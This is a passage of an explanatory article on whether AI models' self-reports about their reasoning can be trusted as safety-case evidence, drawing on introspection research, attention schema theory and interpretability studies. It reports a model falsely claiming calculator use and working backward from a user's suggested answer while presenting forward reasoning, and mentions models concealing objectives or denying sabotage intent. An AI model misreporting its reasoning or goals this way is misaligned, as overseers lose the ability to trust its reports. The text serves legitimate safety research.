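# Simplified self-models in AI and the reliability of self-reports in safety cases

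## What self-models and self-reports are, and why safety cases use them

In AI research, a self-report is any statement a model produces about its own internal states, reasons, confidence, abilities or goals. When a user asks a large language model how it reached an answer, how sure it is, or what its goals are, the model usually replies in fluent first-person prose. Safety assessors are interested in these replies because a model's reasons and goals are hard to see from outside.

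When a model describes its own computation, it may draw on that computation, on the text of the conversation, which any other reader can also see, or on what its training data contain about how people and AI systems talk about themselves. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) that training text includes many demonstrations of introspection, so a model can act like an introspective agent whether or not it is one. The wording of a self-report does not show which source it came from, because the same sentence can come from any of them.

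### How a transformer computes

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. The network's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes an input. They change with every input, whereas the network's weights stay fixed after training.

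A layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the numbers at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, associate the MLPs with the recall of facts. Neither part overwrites what was there before. Each adds its output to a running total, the residual stream:

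stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

At each layer, the stream is the sum of the token's original numbers and everything earlier layers have added, so later layers can use the results of earlier ones. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for each possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

When a model describes an earlier computation, it can draw on activations from that computation. For example, when it writes "I was fairly sure", attention can fetch activations from the positions where it produced its answer. But attention in a given layer can fetch only what the layers below it computed at earlier positions, so a result that first appears in a late layer is available only to the few layers above it, which have little processing left to put it into words. The model can also draw on the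 text it has written, because every token comes back to it as input, and an outside reader can see those tokens too.

### Self-models, confabulation and privileged access

A self-model is a system's internal representation of its own states or processing, which it can use for control, prediction or report. Neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory holds that the brain has a simplified model of its own attention. Lindsey describes earlier work that found a small example of a self-model in a language model. It was a mechanism that registers whether the model knows a given person or thing, and it appeared to operate separately from the mechanisms that retrieve the facts. If they are separate, the first can register something as known when the others can't retrieve the facts, and the model may then claim knowledge it lacks.

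The concept of confabulation comes from the study of human patients and was later applied to everyday explanation. In *Stranger than Fiction*, the philosopher Bortolotti (2017) says that people confabulate when they tell a story they believe but the relevant evidence does not support. Confabulation therefore differs from lying, and a confabulated story can be correct by accident. Sincerity is difficult to establish in a language model, so a definition that does not require it works better for models. Under this definition, a model confabulates when it gives a plausible account of its own processing that the processing did not produce. Barez and colleagues trace the problem to training, which rewards fluent and knowledgeable text but gives no particular reward for faithful reports. They treat strategic misreporting, in which a model conceals its objectives, as a different failure. A model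 must have some access to its goal to lie about it, but does not need that access to confabulate.

A system has privileged access when it has information about itself that an outside observer of its inputs and outputs lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) uses hunger as an example. You know that you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, while other people have to go by your face, your words or a physiological measurement. Under the paper's strict definition for language models, a model has privileged access to a quantity if it can reliably recover that quantity because its internal states encode it, and an observer who knows only the input and output text cannot.

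A dispute over sampling temperature, the setting that makes the choice of the next token more or less random, shows why it matters to compare a model's self-report with a second party's judgment. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposed a "lightweight" definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the two. Its examples included a model that correctly judged its own temperature after writing a sentence. In response, *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) reported that models asked for a "crazy" sentence generally said their temperature was high whatever the real setting was, and models asked for a "factual" one said it was low. Models also judged their own temperature no better than a different model that read the same prompt and sentence.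 The model that wrote the sentence had an advantage in principle, because it could have compared its words with the probabilities it had given them, but the results show no sign that it did.

Other tests have had different results. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour and found that they predicted it better than other models trained on records of that behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

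### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey sets four conditions that a model's description of its own state must meet before it demonstrates introspective awareness.

| Criterion | What it requires | A self-report that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true. | A model claims to know something that it does not know. |
| Grounding | If the internal state were different, the description would be different too. | A model correctly calls itself a transformer, but only because its training taught it to say so. |
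| Internality | The state influences the description inside the model, without a detour through the model's own written output. | A model concludes that a user has got past its safeguards, after reading its own strange replies. |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers that it is in the state before or while it puts this into words. | Experimenters push the activations towards the word "love", and the model ends the sentence "I am thinking about" with "love". |

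The fourth criterion is the hardest to test. In the "love" example, the push is enough to produce the word, even if nothing in the model registers that a thought about love is present. Lindsey therefore asks the model whether it notices an unexpected thought. Answering "yes" takes a further step, because the word "yes" is not part of the inserted concept, but Lindsey counts this only as indirect evidence. The first three criteria already give a usable definition of introspection as a self-report that is accurate because it depends on the internal state it describes, through a route inside the system.

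None of the criteria refers to experience, and Lindsey leaves open whether models have any. Even for humans, philosophers disagree about whether introspection is closely related to consciousness or is an elaborate illusion, as Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) describes. Researchers can measure how reliable models' self-reports are without knowing whether models have experiences.

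### Where self-reports enter a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) divides a safety case into a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes the argument as a rule that connects what we know or assume to the claim under investigation.

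Suppose a company wants to let a model write and run code on its servers. In its safety case, the company might claim that the model will not insert hidden flaws in this deployment. As evidence, it might cite test results, monitoring logs and a transcript in which the model denies any wish to sabotage the code. The transcript supports the claim only if a model like this one would be unlikely to deny such a wish if it had one. That premise is an empirical claim about self-reports, and it needs its own evidence.

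A safety case can avoid the problem by arguing that the model is not capable of the harm in question. AISI began its work on safety cases with more advanced models in mind, for which that argument would no longer be enough. A safety case for such a model has to address what the model is disposed to do, and behavioural tests cover only some of the situations it will meet. Self-reports are attractive here partly because they are easy to obtain. As Barez and colleagues note, they require no special tools or access to the model's internals, only a follow-up question in an ordinary chat window.

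Several kinds of self-report can serve as evidence:

- Interview answers, in which a tester asks about the model's goals or whether it would act differently if nobody were watching.
- Explanations of a particular answer or action. These include the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer.
- Confidence statements, which could support a rule that sends doubtful cases to a human.
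- Admissions of misconduct, for instance that the model cheated on a task or was pursuing a hidden objective.

### Random and systematic error

How much a wrong self-report weakens a safety case depends on whether the error is random or systematic. Suppose one thermometer's readings vary randomly and are typically two degrees off in either direction, while another always reads two degrees low. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings, so the average of 100 readings from the first thermometer will typically be off by about 0.2 degrees. Averaging doesn't reduce the second thermometer's error, but anyone who knows about the fault can correct a single reading by adding two degrees.

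The same holds when a tester questions a model. Barez and colleagues recommend repeating or paraphrasing a question to check whether the answers vary, but a model that leaves out the same influence every time will pass. If the omission is known and stable, the author of a safety case can avoid relying on that kind of answer.

A thermometer's readings can be corrected only if they still change with the temperature. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is accurate on some days, but it is never grounded, in Lindsey's terms, and no adjustment will make it useful. The thermometer that reads low is a much better instrument because it is grounded, even though it is inaccurate.

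### Human reports about choices

People make systematic errors of this kind about themselves. The classic evidence is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and almost everyone denied its influence when the interviewer suggested it.

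Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions from general theories about what plausibly causes what. Another of their experiments supports this conclusion. Students read an excerpt from a novel, with one passage removed for some of them. The passage made no detectable difference to the excerpt's emotional impact, but most of the students who read it said it had increased the impact. Those who had not read it predicted almost exactly the effects that the others wrongly reported, so an outsider could have given much the same reports.

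Nisbett and Wilson allowed that some participants in the stocking study may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Bortolotti suggests that position may have made the chosen pair look brighter. In that case, "it was the brightest" would accurately explain the choice, even though the participant's belief about brightness was false. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that readers who took the study to show that introspection is untrustworthy were mistaken about what introspection is supposed to access.

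Experiments on choice blindness avoid part of this difficulty, because the experimenters know that the participant never made the choice being explained. Participants picked the more attractive of two photographed faces, and on some trials the experimenter secretly swapped the cards before asking them to explain their choice. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) report in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* that participants caught no more than 26 per cent of the swaps in the original study. In a second study, they compared 228 explanations of real choices with 163 explanations of choices participants had not made, and found very few differences.

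More recent work limits how far these findings reach. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes or films that varied on nine attributes, then say how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between the stated weights and those that best fitted the choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. The difference from the stocking study is probably due partly to the questions. People readily think of size as a reason to rent a home, but not of position on a table as a reason to prefer a stocking, and Nisbett and Wilson's theory predicts accurate reports when the real cause is a plausible one. But Morris and colleagues also paid outside observers to infer the weights from a full record of each person's choices, and the choosers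 were still more accurate. Shared theories about plausible causes do not explain that advantage. It may come from access to the decision as it happened, or from already knowing their own tastes.

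## Attention schema theory and the neural networks built to test it

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their choices using shared theories about what causes what. Attention schema theory, which Graziano first proposed in 2011, points to another source of systematic error. It holds that the brain automatically builds a simplified model of its own attention, called an attention schema, and uses it to control attention. People also draw on this schema when they describe their own minds. The schema leaves out how attention works, so their descriptions leave it out too.

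If that is right, reports about awareness resemble the thermometer that always reads low: they are grounded but inaccurate.

Attention schema theory makes a claim about control and a claim about report. The first is that a brain controls its attention better when it has a model of that attention. The second is that people's statements about their awareness come from the same model. The first could be true without the second, because a brain might use the model to control attention but not to produce reports. Researchers have built several neural networks to test the theory, but none describes itself in words, so they test the claim about control much more than the claim about report.

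### Why a brain would model its own attention

The senses deliver far more information than a brain can process in depth. Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, treat attention as a competition between signals. When you look at an apple on a crowded table, the signals for the apple may win and suppress those for the other objects. The apple then has more influence on what you decide, do and remember. A stimulus can win from the bottom up, because it is bright or sudden. The brain can also bias the competition from the top down, towards whatever matters for the current task, and the theory is mainly about this top-down control.

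To move an arm towards a cup, the brain could try out muscle forces and repeat the ones that succeed, or it could select forces using a simplified model of how they move the arm. Engineers call the second approach model-based control. *Bayesian theories of consciousness*, a review by Rorot (2021), cites the Good Regulator theorem, which holds that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of that system. The theorem gives attention schema theory less support than it may seem to, because a controller can hold the necessary information implicitly, spread across its connections, without a separate model that could also supply a report.

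The precedent for a separate model is the body schema, the brain's model of the body's shape and current position. It is simplified and sometimes wrong. If you leave your left hand under a table for a few minutes, the schema loses track of it, and you will find it hard to point to the hand from above. If something moves your arm as you reach for a cup and the schema does not register the change, you may reach too far and knock the cup over. People can also describe what the body schema contains. *Toward a standard model of consciousness* (Graziano, Guterstam and colleagues, 2019) mentions amputees who can report the state of a limb that now exists only in the model.

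Graziano and his co-authors argue that attention poses a similar control problem. A loud noise can pull attention away from a task much as a push can move an arm, and a controller that doesn't register the shift will struggle to correct it. They also propose that a model of attention would help to predict what someone else will do next, since people tend to act on what they attend to.

### From the model to the report

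Graziano and Webb propose that a person can say "I am aware of the apple" because the brain links three representations, written S+A+V. V is the visual representation of the apple, which supports statements about its colour and shape. S is a model of the self, including the body. A is the attention schema, which represents the relation between the self and the apple. Without A, a person could describe the apple and their own posture but would have no basis for saying they are aware of the apple.

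The body schema leaves out where muscles attach to bones, because the brain can control an arm without that information. The attention schema likewise leaves out neurons, synapses and the competition between signals. It represents attention as something that has a rough location inside the head, can take hold of an object and makes it possible to act on that object. A person who is attending to an apple and describes this content will describe a mental possession of the apple that seems to have no physical basis.

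Graziano and Webb's comparison with colour suggests why awareness seems non-physical. The brain represents a complicated spectrum of reflected light as a simple property, colour, but colour still has a definite place, borders and brightness. Attention has no sharp location and no brightness, so a model of it has few physical properties to represent even before the brain simplifies it. Omission alone doesn't explain the impression, because the body schema omits muscles too, and people don't conclude that their arms, which have visible shapes, are non-physical.

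The theory belongs to a family of views known as illusionism, which holds that consciousness is not quite what people take it to be. Graziano prefers the word "caricature" to "illusion", which suggests to most people that the thing described does not exist. *Illusionism Big and Small* (Graziano, 2024) compares a report of awareness to a picture of a house that has been photocopied too many times. The picture makes the house look small and flat with smudged edges, but there is a real house behind it, which in the theory is attention.

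The choice between "caricature" and "illusion" matters for self-reports in general, because a listener can learn something from a caricature but not from an illusion in the everyday sense. The photocopies also stand for several stages of processing, which Graziano describes as a chain from the real item to an automatic model of it, then to higher cognition and finally to speech. A listener can't tell from a wrong report alone which stage introduced the error.

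People are nevertheless very sure that they have the kind of awareness they describe. Graziano and colleagues give two reasons. People cannot switch the model off by thinking about it, just as they cannot decide to see an apple as a butterfly. The brain also tracks whether a representation comes from the world or from imagination, and it classifies this model as real. On this account, certainty reflects how the brain has classified the information and is not evidence that the information is accurate.

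### Attention without awareness

If awareness of a stimulus depends on the attention schema, then a person who attends to something without being aware of it has a gap in the schema. The theory makes the testable prediction that this person can still attend to the stimulus but will control that attention poorly.

There is good evidence that attention can occur without awareness. In blindsight, which follows damage to the visual system, patients deny seeing anything in part of their visual field but can accurately judge what is there. One such patient could direct attention to places in the blind region, which improved the patient's performance there.

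Graziano and Webb rely on a handful of experiments to show that people control attention poorly without awareness. In one, by McCormick, a cue appeared on one side of a screen and the target usually followed on the opposite side, so the best strategy was to move attention away from the cue. Participants did this when they were aware of the cue, but when they were unaware of it, their attention stayed on the cue's side and their performance suffered. In another experiment, participants identified letters in the centre of a screen while dots moved at the edge. The dots disrupted the task most when their motion was too weak to notice. Simple accounts that treat awareness as just a high level of attention would predict the opposite.

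These results fit the theory, but they may have another explanation. To draw attention without awareness, experimenters usually have to make a stimulus very faint or mask it with another one, so the stimuli people don't notice may also be weaker than the ones they do. A weak signal might fail to trigger the processes that suppress distractions, whether or not the brain models its attention. Graziano and colleagues accept that the findings don't prove the theory and that there may be other explanations.

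The reverse case, awareness without attention, is a bigger problem for the theory. Graziano and Webb think it unlikely but don't rule it out, because the brain could mistakenly attach its model of attention to the wrong object. The theory is harder to refute if it can accommodate a mismatch in either direction, so its prediction about control is a more useful test.

### Objections to the theory

One objection is that the choice of attention looks arbitrary, since brains also make decisions and store memories, and may have simplified models of these processes too. Graziano and colleagues reply that neither process goes closely with awareness. For example, you can be just as aware when you recall a holiday as when you watch a film. Attention matches awareness much better, because both have a target, select a little of the available information, come in degrees, and apply to thoughts and emotions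 as well as sights and sounds. But we would also expect a close match if awareness were simply one result of attention, so the argument still needs the evidence about control.

Stephen Fleming, whose account Rorot compares with Graziano's, disagrees with Graziano about what the brain is modelling. Fleming treats awareness as a judgment about whether perception has any content, recorded in a single variable in the brain's model of the world. Information about attention can help settle unclear cases but is not enough to determine awareness. The two accounts still have a similar consequence for the reliability of self-reports. A single variable is far simpler than the perceptual processing it summarises, so a report based on it would also omit most of that processing.

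Graziano argues that a state inside the brain can influence speech only if neurons register it and encode information about it. The brain has a complicated pattern of blood flow, for instance, but nobody can report theirs by introspection. The same must hold for experience, whatever it is. This is his reply to the many people who feel that no theory of this sort is needed because they say they are conscious simply because they are. The argument doesn't establish that experience is only information, and someone who believes it involves something more could still accept that reports depend on a representation of that extra element. It is much harder to deny that any system, including a machine, can report a state accurately only if information about that state reaches whatever produces the report, except by luck or from outside knowledge.

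### An agent that steers a window of attention

Experimenters can remove an artificial agent's attention schema and leave everything else in place, which they can't do with a person's, if people have one. Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, trained a small network to play catch. The agent had three layers of 200 artificial neurons and learned by trial and error from rewards.

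A ball fell through a 10×10 grid of pixels in ten steps, changing direction at an unpredictable point. On every step, each pixel without the ball had a 50 per cent chance of turning black, so the ball was very hard to pick out. The agent's attention was a 3×3 window free of this noise, which it could move by one pixel per step. It also moved a paddle along the bottom row. The agent gained half a point for each step on which the window contained the ball and lost half a point otherwise, for a maximum tracking score of 5. It gained 2 points for catching the ball and lost 2 for missing it.

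The attention schema was a second 10×10 grid that showed where the window was. It gave no information about the ball or about the fact that the window removed noise.

After 150,000 training games, agents with the schema reached a tracking score of about 3.5 and a catching score of about 0.8. Both scores fell sharply when the experimenters blanked out the schema in test games, but that could mean only that the agents had come to rely on it. Agents that trained without a schema from the start are a more informative comparison, because they had every opportunity to find another strategy. Their tracking score reached only about 0.4.

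These agents failed even though the information they needed was available. Wilterson and Graziano point out that a clear patch in a noisy grid reveals where the window is, but the agents had to extract this from the noise, while the schema presented it directly. The experiment therefore shows that an explicit representation of attention can make learning much easier, but not that a separate representation is necessary. Wilterson and Graziano accept that a larger network or longer training might have learned the task without one.

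### A schema that the agent learned to use

In the original game, the second grid was wired to copy the window's position. Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, asked whether an agent would learn to track its own attention if nobody forced it to. They adapted the game so that the agent could move a black square in the second grid independently of the window. The square had no effect on the ball, the paddle or the noise, so it was useful only as a note from the agent to itself.

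| Condition | Tracking score (maximum 4) | Catching score (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent moves the square as it has learned to | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| Square moves at random during the test | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| Experimenters remove the square during the test | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| Agent trains without the square | −0.39 | −0.84 |
| Square always copies the window | 3.73 | 1.77 |

The agent clearly relied on the square, but as a source of hints that complemented what it could already see, not as a copy of the window. Piefke and colleagues trained a separate network to work out the window's position. The network was right 61 per cent of the time from the square alone, compared with 1.6 per cent by chance and 40 per cent when the square moved at random. It was right 60 per cent of the time from the visible game alone, and 81 per cent from both together.

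The square was most useful at intermediate levels of noise. When every pixel outside the window was black, for example, the window stood out, and the agent lost little if the square moved at random. This suggests that a learning system develops a schema when it needs to know the state of its attention and can't easily infer it from its input.

The result also shows how a self-model could work well for control but produce inaccurate reports. The agent with the learned square performed as well as the one with an exact copy, and it almost never lost the ball. But if it had been able to speak and had described the window from the square alone, it would often have been wrong. For control, a self-model only has to supply the information the agent can't get elsewhere, but an outside listener may need the rest too. Success on a task is therefore weak evidence that the agent's self-model would give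 accurate reports.

### Agents that work together

If a schema helps an agent predict what others will do, it should help most in cooperative tasks. In *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023) compared five designs that used the same type of attention as transformers. One had attention but no model of it. Others placed a second network before attention, after it or alongside it. In the design that followed attention schema theory, the second network learned to predict the output of the agent's attention and controlled that attention by switching individual attention scores on or off.

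In one game, agents that could each see only part of the space had to avoid ghosts. In another, two agents cleaned a maze as fast as they could. The schema design did best in both. The evidence is weak, though. Liu and colleagues call the results preliminary and the advantage marginal. A variant that chose its actions from the predicted output of attention, instead of the actual output, was also among the best, so it isn't clear that better control of attention produced the gain. Liu and colleagues also didn't test whether an agent's schema contained information about its partners' attention.

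In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) trained image-recognising transformers to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. Half of the networks also had an attention schema, adapted from Liu and colleagues' design, and had to predict their own attention as well as classify the picture. Training weighted classification at 0.95 and prediction at 0.05.

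Each network could then act as a sender or a receiver. The experimenters recorded a sender's attention scores while it classified pictures, and shuffled them to make a second set. They trained only the receiver's final block, with its other weights frozen, to tell real attention from shuffled attention. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. The sender and receiver could each have a schema or not, which gave four combinations. Each figure below is the average of 27 measurements.

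| | Receiver with schema | Receiver without schema |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender with schema** | 80.87% | 70.61% |
| **Sender without schema** | 54.58% | 52.78% |

A schema in the receiver raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points on average, and a schema in the sender raised it by about 22. A self-model therefore made a network slightly better at judging other networks' attention and made its own attention much easier for others to judge. Networks with and without a schema classified pictures about equally well and learned a second picture task equally well, so the benefit doesn't look like a general effect of a larger network.

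The size of the sender effect calls for some caution because the schema in this design also set some attention scores to zero, and the experimenters recorded the scores after this step. These sparser patterns may have been easier for receivers to tell from shuffled ones, whether or not the sender had learned to predict itself. A network that could set scores to zero but had no prediction task would have separated the two explanations, but Farrell and colleagues did not include one.

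In a further experiment, Farrell and colleagues tested cooperation by having two networks colour in a picture together. The pair's reward rose with each new pixel and fell when both chose the same pixel on the same turn. Neither network could see the other's current choice. The average reward was 2.04 when both networks had a schema, 1.91 when one did and 1.76 when neither did. In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema learned to colour more and more pixels while its partner coloured few. The researchers infer that the network without a schema could predict its partner better than its partner could predict it. This again suggests that a schema mainly made a network more predictable.

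### Networks that change to fit their self-models

A possible reason for this effect comes from networks that learned to predict their own activations. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, gave ordinary classifiers extra outputs and trained them to match the activations in one or more of their own inner layers. Training minimised the sum of two errors:

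total error = *w*<sub>c</sub> × classification error + *w*<sub>s</sub> × average of (predicted activation − actual activation)²

The weights *w*<sub>c</sub> and *w*<sub>s</sub> set the importance of each task. In most prediction problems, such as weather forecasting, the only way to reduce the error is to predict better. Here the same training process adjusts both the predictions and the activations, so it can also reduce the error by making the activations easier to predict.

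Suppose one of a network's activations is 0 for half of the inputs and 10 for the other half, and the network always predicts that it will be 5. The squared error is 25. The network could reduce this error by learning which inputs produce which value, or by still predicting 5 and changing the activation to 4 for half of the inputs and 6 for the other half. The second change lowers the squared error to 1, so the self-model becomes more accurate even though its prediction stays the same.

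Premakumar and colleagues looked for signs of this simplification in networks that classified handwritten digits, small colour photographs and film reviews. They removed the extra outputs before measuring so that the networks they compared had identical structures. One measure was the spread of the weights in the final layer, where a narrower spread means more weights are close to zero. The other, the real log canonical threshold, estimates how many parameters a network effectively uses. Both were lower in the networks that modelled themselves. In the digit networks, the second measure fell further as self-prediction counted for more in training, except where training broke down.

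Self-modelling did not improve accuracy on the digits. In the two smallest digit networks, with 64 and 128 units in the inner layer, the two highest weights on self-prediction interfered so much that the networks often failed to learn the digits. The two complexity measures do not directly measure how predictable the activations were. It is plausible that the networks became simpler because this made them easier to predict, and Farrell and colleagues' results fit that interpretation.

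This makes accuracy harder to use as evidence. When a system's account of itself improves with training, the system may have learned to represent its processing better, or its processing may have changed to match the account. In the extreme case, an activation stops varying, so a constant prediction of it is always correct. Such a self-model is accurate without being grounded, like a stuck thermometer that happens to show the right temperature.

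An experimenter can distinguish the two explanations by freezing the network and training only the part that makes the predictions, since any improvement must then come from a better self-model. The experimenter can also test whether an outside observer's predictions improve. If the processing has become simpler, outsiders should also find it easier to predict, as Farrell and colleagues' receivers did with senders that had a schema. Greater accuracy that comes from simpler processing is not a sign of privileged access.

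Such a change might help with safety, because a system that is easier to predict is easier to oversee. But a description of the system after training would be a poor guide to the system before training. The simplification also may not extend beyond the layers the network learns to predict.

### What the experimenters supplied

In all of these experiments, researchers gave the network the means to model itself. Wilterson and Graziano supplied a finished schema. Liu and colleagues built in a dedicated module and trained it to predict attention, as did Farrell and colleagues. Premakumar and colleagues added self-prediction to the training objective. Piefke and colleagues came closest to a schema that develops unaided, because their agent learned what to do with the square. But they still provided the square, made it the same size as the window, started it in the same place and allowed it only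 three movements.

Language models learn mainly by predicting text, and standard training doesn't reward them for predicting their own attention or activations. They could still develop an attention schema if it helped them predict text. Piefke and colleagues' results suggest that this is most likely when the state of attention is useful to know and hard to infer, and it isn't clear that transformers meet this condition. Their agent had to move one window at each step, so it needed to know where the window was. A transformer computes many attention patterns afresh in every layer and has no single window to track. Graziano thinks that current language models lack the stable, automatic self-models that people have, according to PRISM's *Michael Graziano*, a summary of a podcast interview.

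## How models explain their answers, compared with how they reached them

Unlike the networks in these experiments, a language model can describe its own processing in words, and researchers can check the description against other evidence. They call an explanation faithful if it names the factors that caused the answer. A good argument can still be an unfaithful explanation. For example, a student who copies a neighbour's answer and then works out a valid proof has justified the answer without revealing where it came from.

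Researchers can test faithfulness by tracing the computation inside the model. They can also change something in the prompt, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the model's explanation mentions what was changed in the prompt. Tracing gives more detail but works for fewer prompts.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. It identifies two parallel pathways, each made up of features, which are patterns of activity that researchers can link to a concept such as "ends in 6".

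One pathway estimated the size of the sum. Features for "add something near 57" activated a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activated a feature for sums near 92. The other pathway determined the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activated an entry for sums ending in 5 in what amounts to a memorised addition table. The model answered 95, the number close to 92 that ends in 5.

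The researchers then asked the model how it had reached its answer. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens to make 9. Children learn this method at school, and it gives the right answer, but it isn't the method the researchers had found the model using.

The explanation was partly right. The model did combine the 6 and the 9 from memory, as many people do. But the explanation omitted the estimate of the sum's size and included a carried 1 that does not appear in either pathway.

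### How researchers trace a calculation

Lindsey and colleagues call their diagram of such pathways an attribution graph. A model's own neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. They labelled the features by looking at the inputs that activate them. For the addition features, they gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature.

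For each prompt, they then built a version of the model in which these features replace the MLPs. This version keeps the attention patterns that the original model had on that prompt. It also includes a correction wherever the features fail to reproduce the original activations. With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

effect of A on B = activation of A × strength of the connection from A to B

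The input to B is the sum of all such effects. Researchers can therefore start from the answer, 95, find the features that contributed most to it, and work back to the tokens in the prompt. They drop the connections that contribute little and group features with similar roles.

The graph describes a replacement for the original model, so the result is a hypothesis about the original. To test it, researchers suppress or swap features in the original model and check whether its output changes as expected from the graph. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98, which has the same tens digit and the last digit that 9 + 9 would give. When they suppressed the features for the final 9, the answer was 91, although the same logic would give 92. The tests therefore support two separate pathways better than they support every detail of the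 graph.

Lindsey and colleagues found that the same addition-table feature was active in academic citations. To predict the year in which volume 36 of one journal appeared, the model had to add 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

The method has serious gaps. It gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were ones where it worked. Because the graph takes the attention patterns as given, it can't show why the model attended to one part of the text and not another. The corrections have no interpretation, so the graph can't explain any computation in them. The model could therefore have carried a 1 in a step the graph leaves out.

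Research on other models makes this less likely. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes separate circuits for different digit positions, and *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) cites several studies of large language models that found rules of thumb and no sign of right-to-left carrying. A signal that looks like a carry can also be something else. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, reports such a signal in a Llama model. It was probably the tens digit of the answer, which always changed together with the carry in the test problems.

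### A self-model or a remembered method

The model's explanation can be accounted for in at least two ways. The model may have a simplified self-model of how it adds, and may have described that self-model. Or it may have repeated a method common in human writing. Lindsey and colleagues favour the second account. They point out that a model learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training data, but learns to add through whatever changes to its weights produce correct answers. Nothing in this process makes the model's explanation match how it adds.

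The content of the explanation also fits a remembered method better than a simplified self-model, because the explanation added a step, and a self-model that was merely simplified would only leave steps out. But simplified models can also misdescribe what they represent, as the attention schema does when it represents attention as something that takes hold of an object. The wording therefore doesn't settle the matter. The attribution graph doesn't settle it either, because Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model produced the answer 95, not how it produced the explanation.

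A better test would change how a model adds without changing its answers. The model's explanation should then change too if it comes from a self-model that tracks the processing, but not if it comes from a remembered method.

*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* suggests a way to change how a model adds. It describes a small transformer, trained on multiplication, that builds an explicit representation of the carry. The training format put a space before each digit of the answer, and the model used these spaces to hold the carry. Researchers could try to train two copies of a language model on sums, one in a format that leads it to carry and one in a format that doesn't, without giving either copy any new text about methods of addition. If both copies' explanations then mentioned carrying the 1, they would almost certainly be describing a remembered method. If only the copy that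 carries mentioned it, its explanation would be grounded in how it reached the answer.

The researchers would have to confirm that the first copy carries. *Modular Arithmetic* describes a suitable check. While a model adds 347 + 231, the experimenters replace the activations of its tens-digit circuit with those from 347 + 482, where the tens produce a carry. The answer should be 528 if the circuit passes on only a digit, and 628 if it also passes on the carry.

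An easier test is based on Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders. Researchers could ask the model how a different system, or a person, worked out 36 + 59. If it gave the same account for them as for itself, there would be no sign that it had used information about itself. This result would be weaker evidence, though, because a model with a real self-model might also use it to describe others.

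### Written steps that match the calculation and steps that don't

In the addition example, the model explained its answer after giving it. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so the written steps can be part of how the model reaches it. Lindsey and colleagues examined three cases, and the written steps played this role in only one.

In the first case, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64. It wrote that the square root of 64 is 8, and the attribution graph showed that it had computed this. When the researchers suggested wrong answers in the prompt, the model sometimes second-guessed itself but still reached the correct one.

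In the second case, the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it could not calculate directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, although it had no access to one. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, so its answer was probably a guess.

The third case used the same cosine, but the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5. The graph shows that the model divided 4 by 5 and wrote the result, 0.8, as the cosine. It worked backward from the user's answer, although its written steps go forward from the cosine to the final answer. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for division by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model wrote steps that led to the new one.

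The last check requires only the ability to edit the prompt, not access to the model's activations. The tester changes a suggested answer and sees whether the model's written reasoning changes with it. Researchers can therefore test many more models and questions, but the check shows only whether the explanation omits a particular influence, not how the model reached its answer.

### Hints that change the answer

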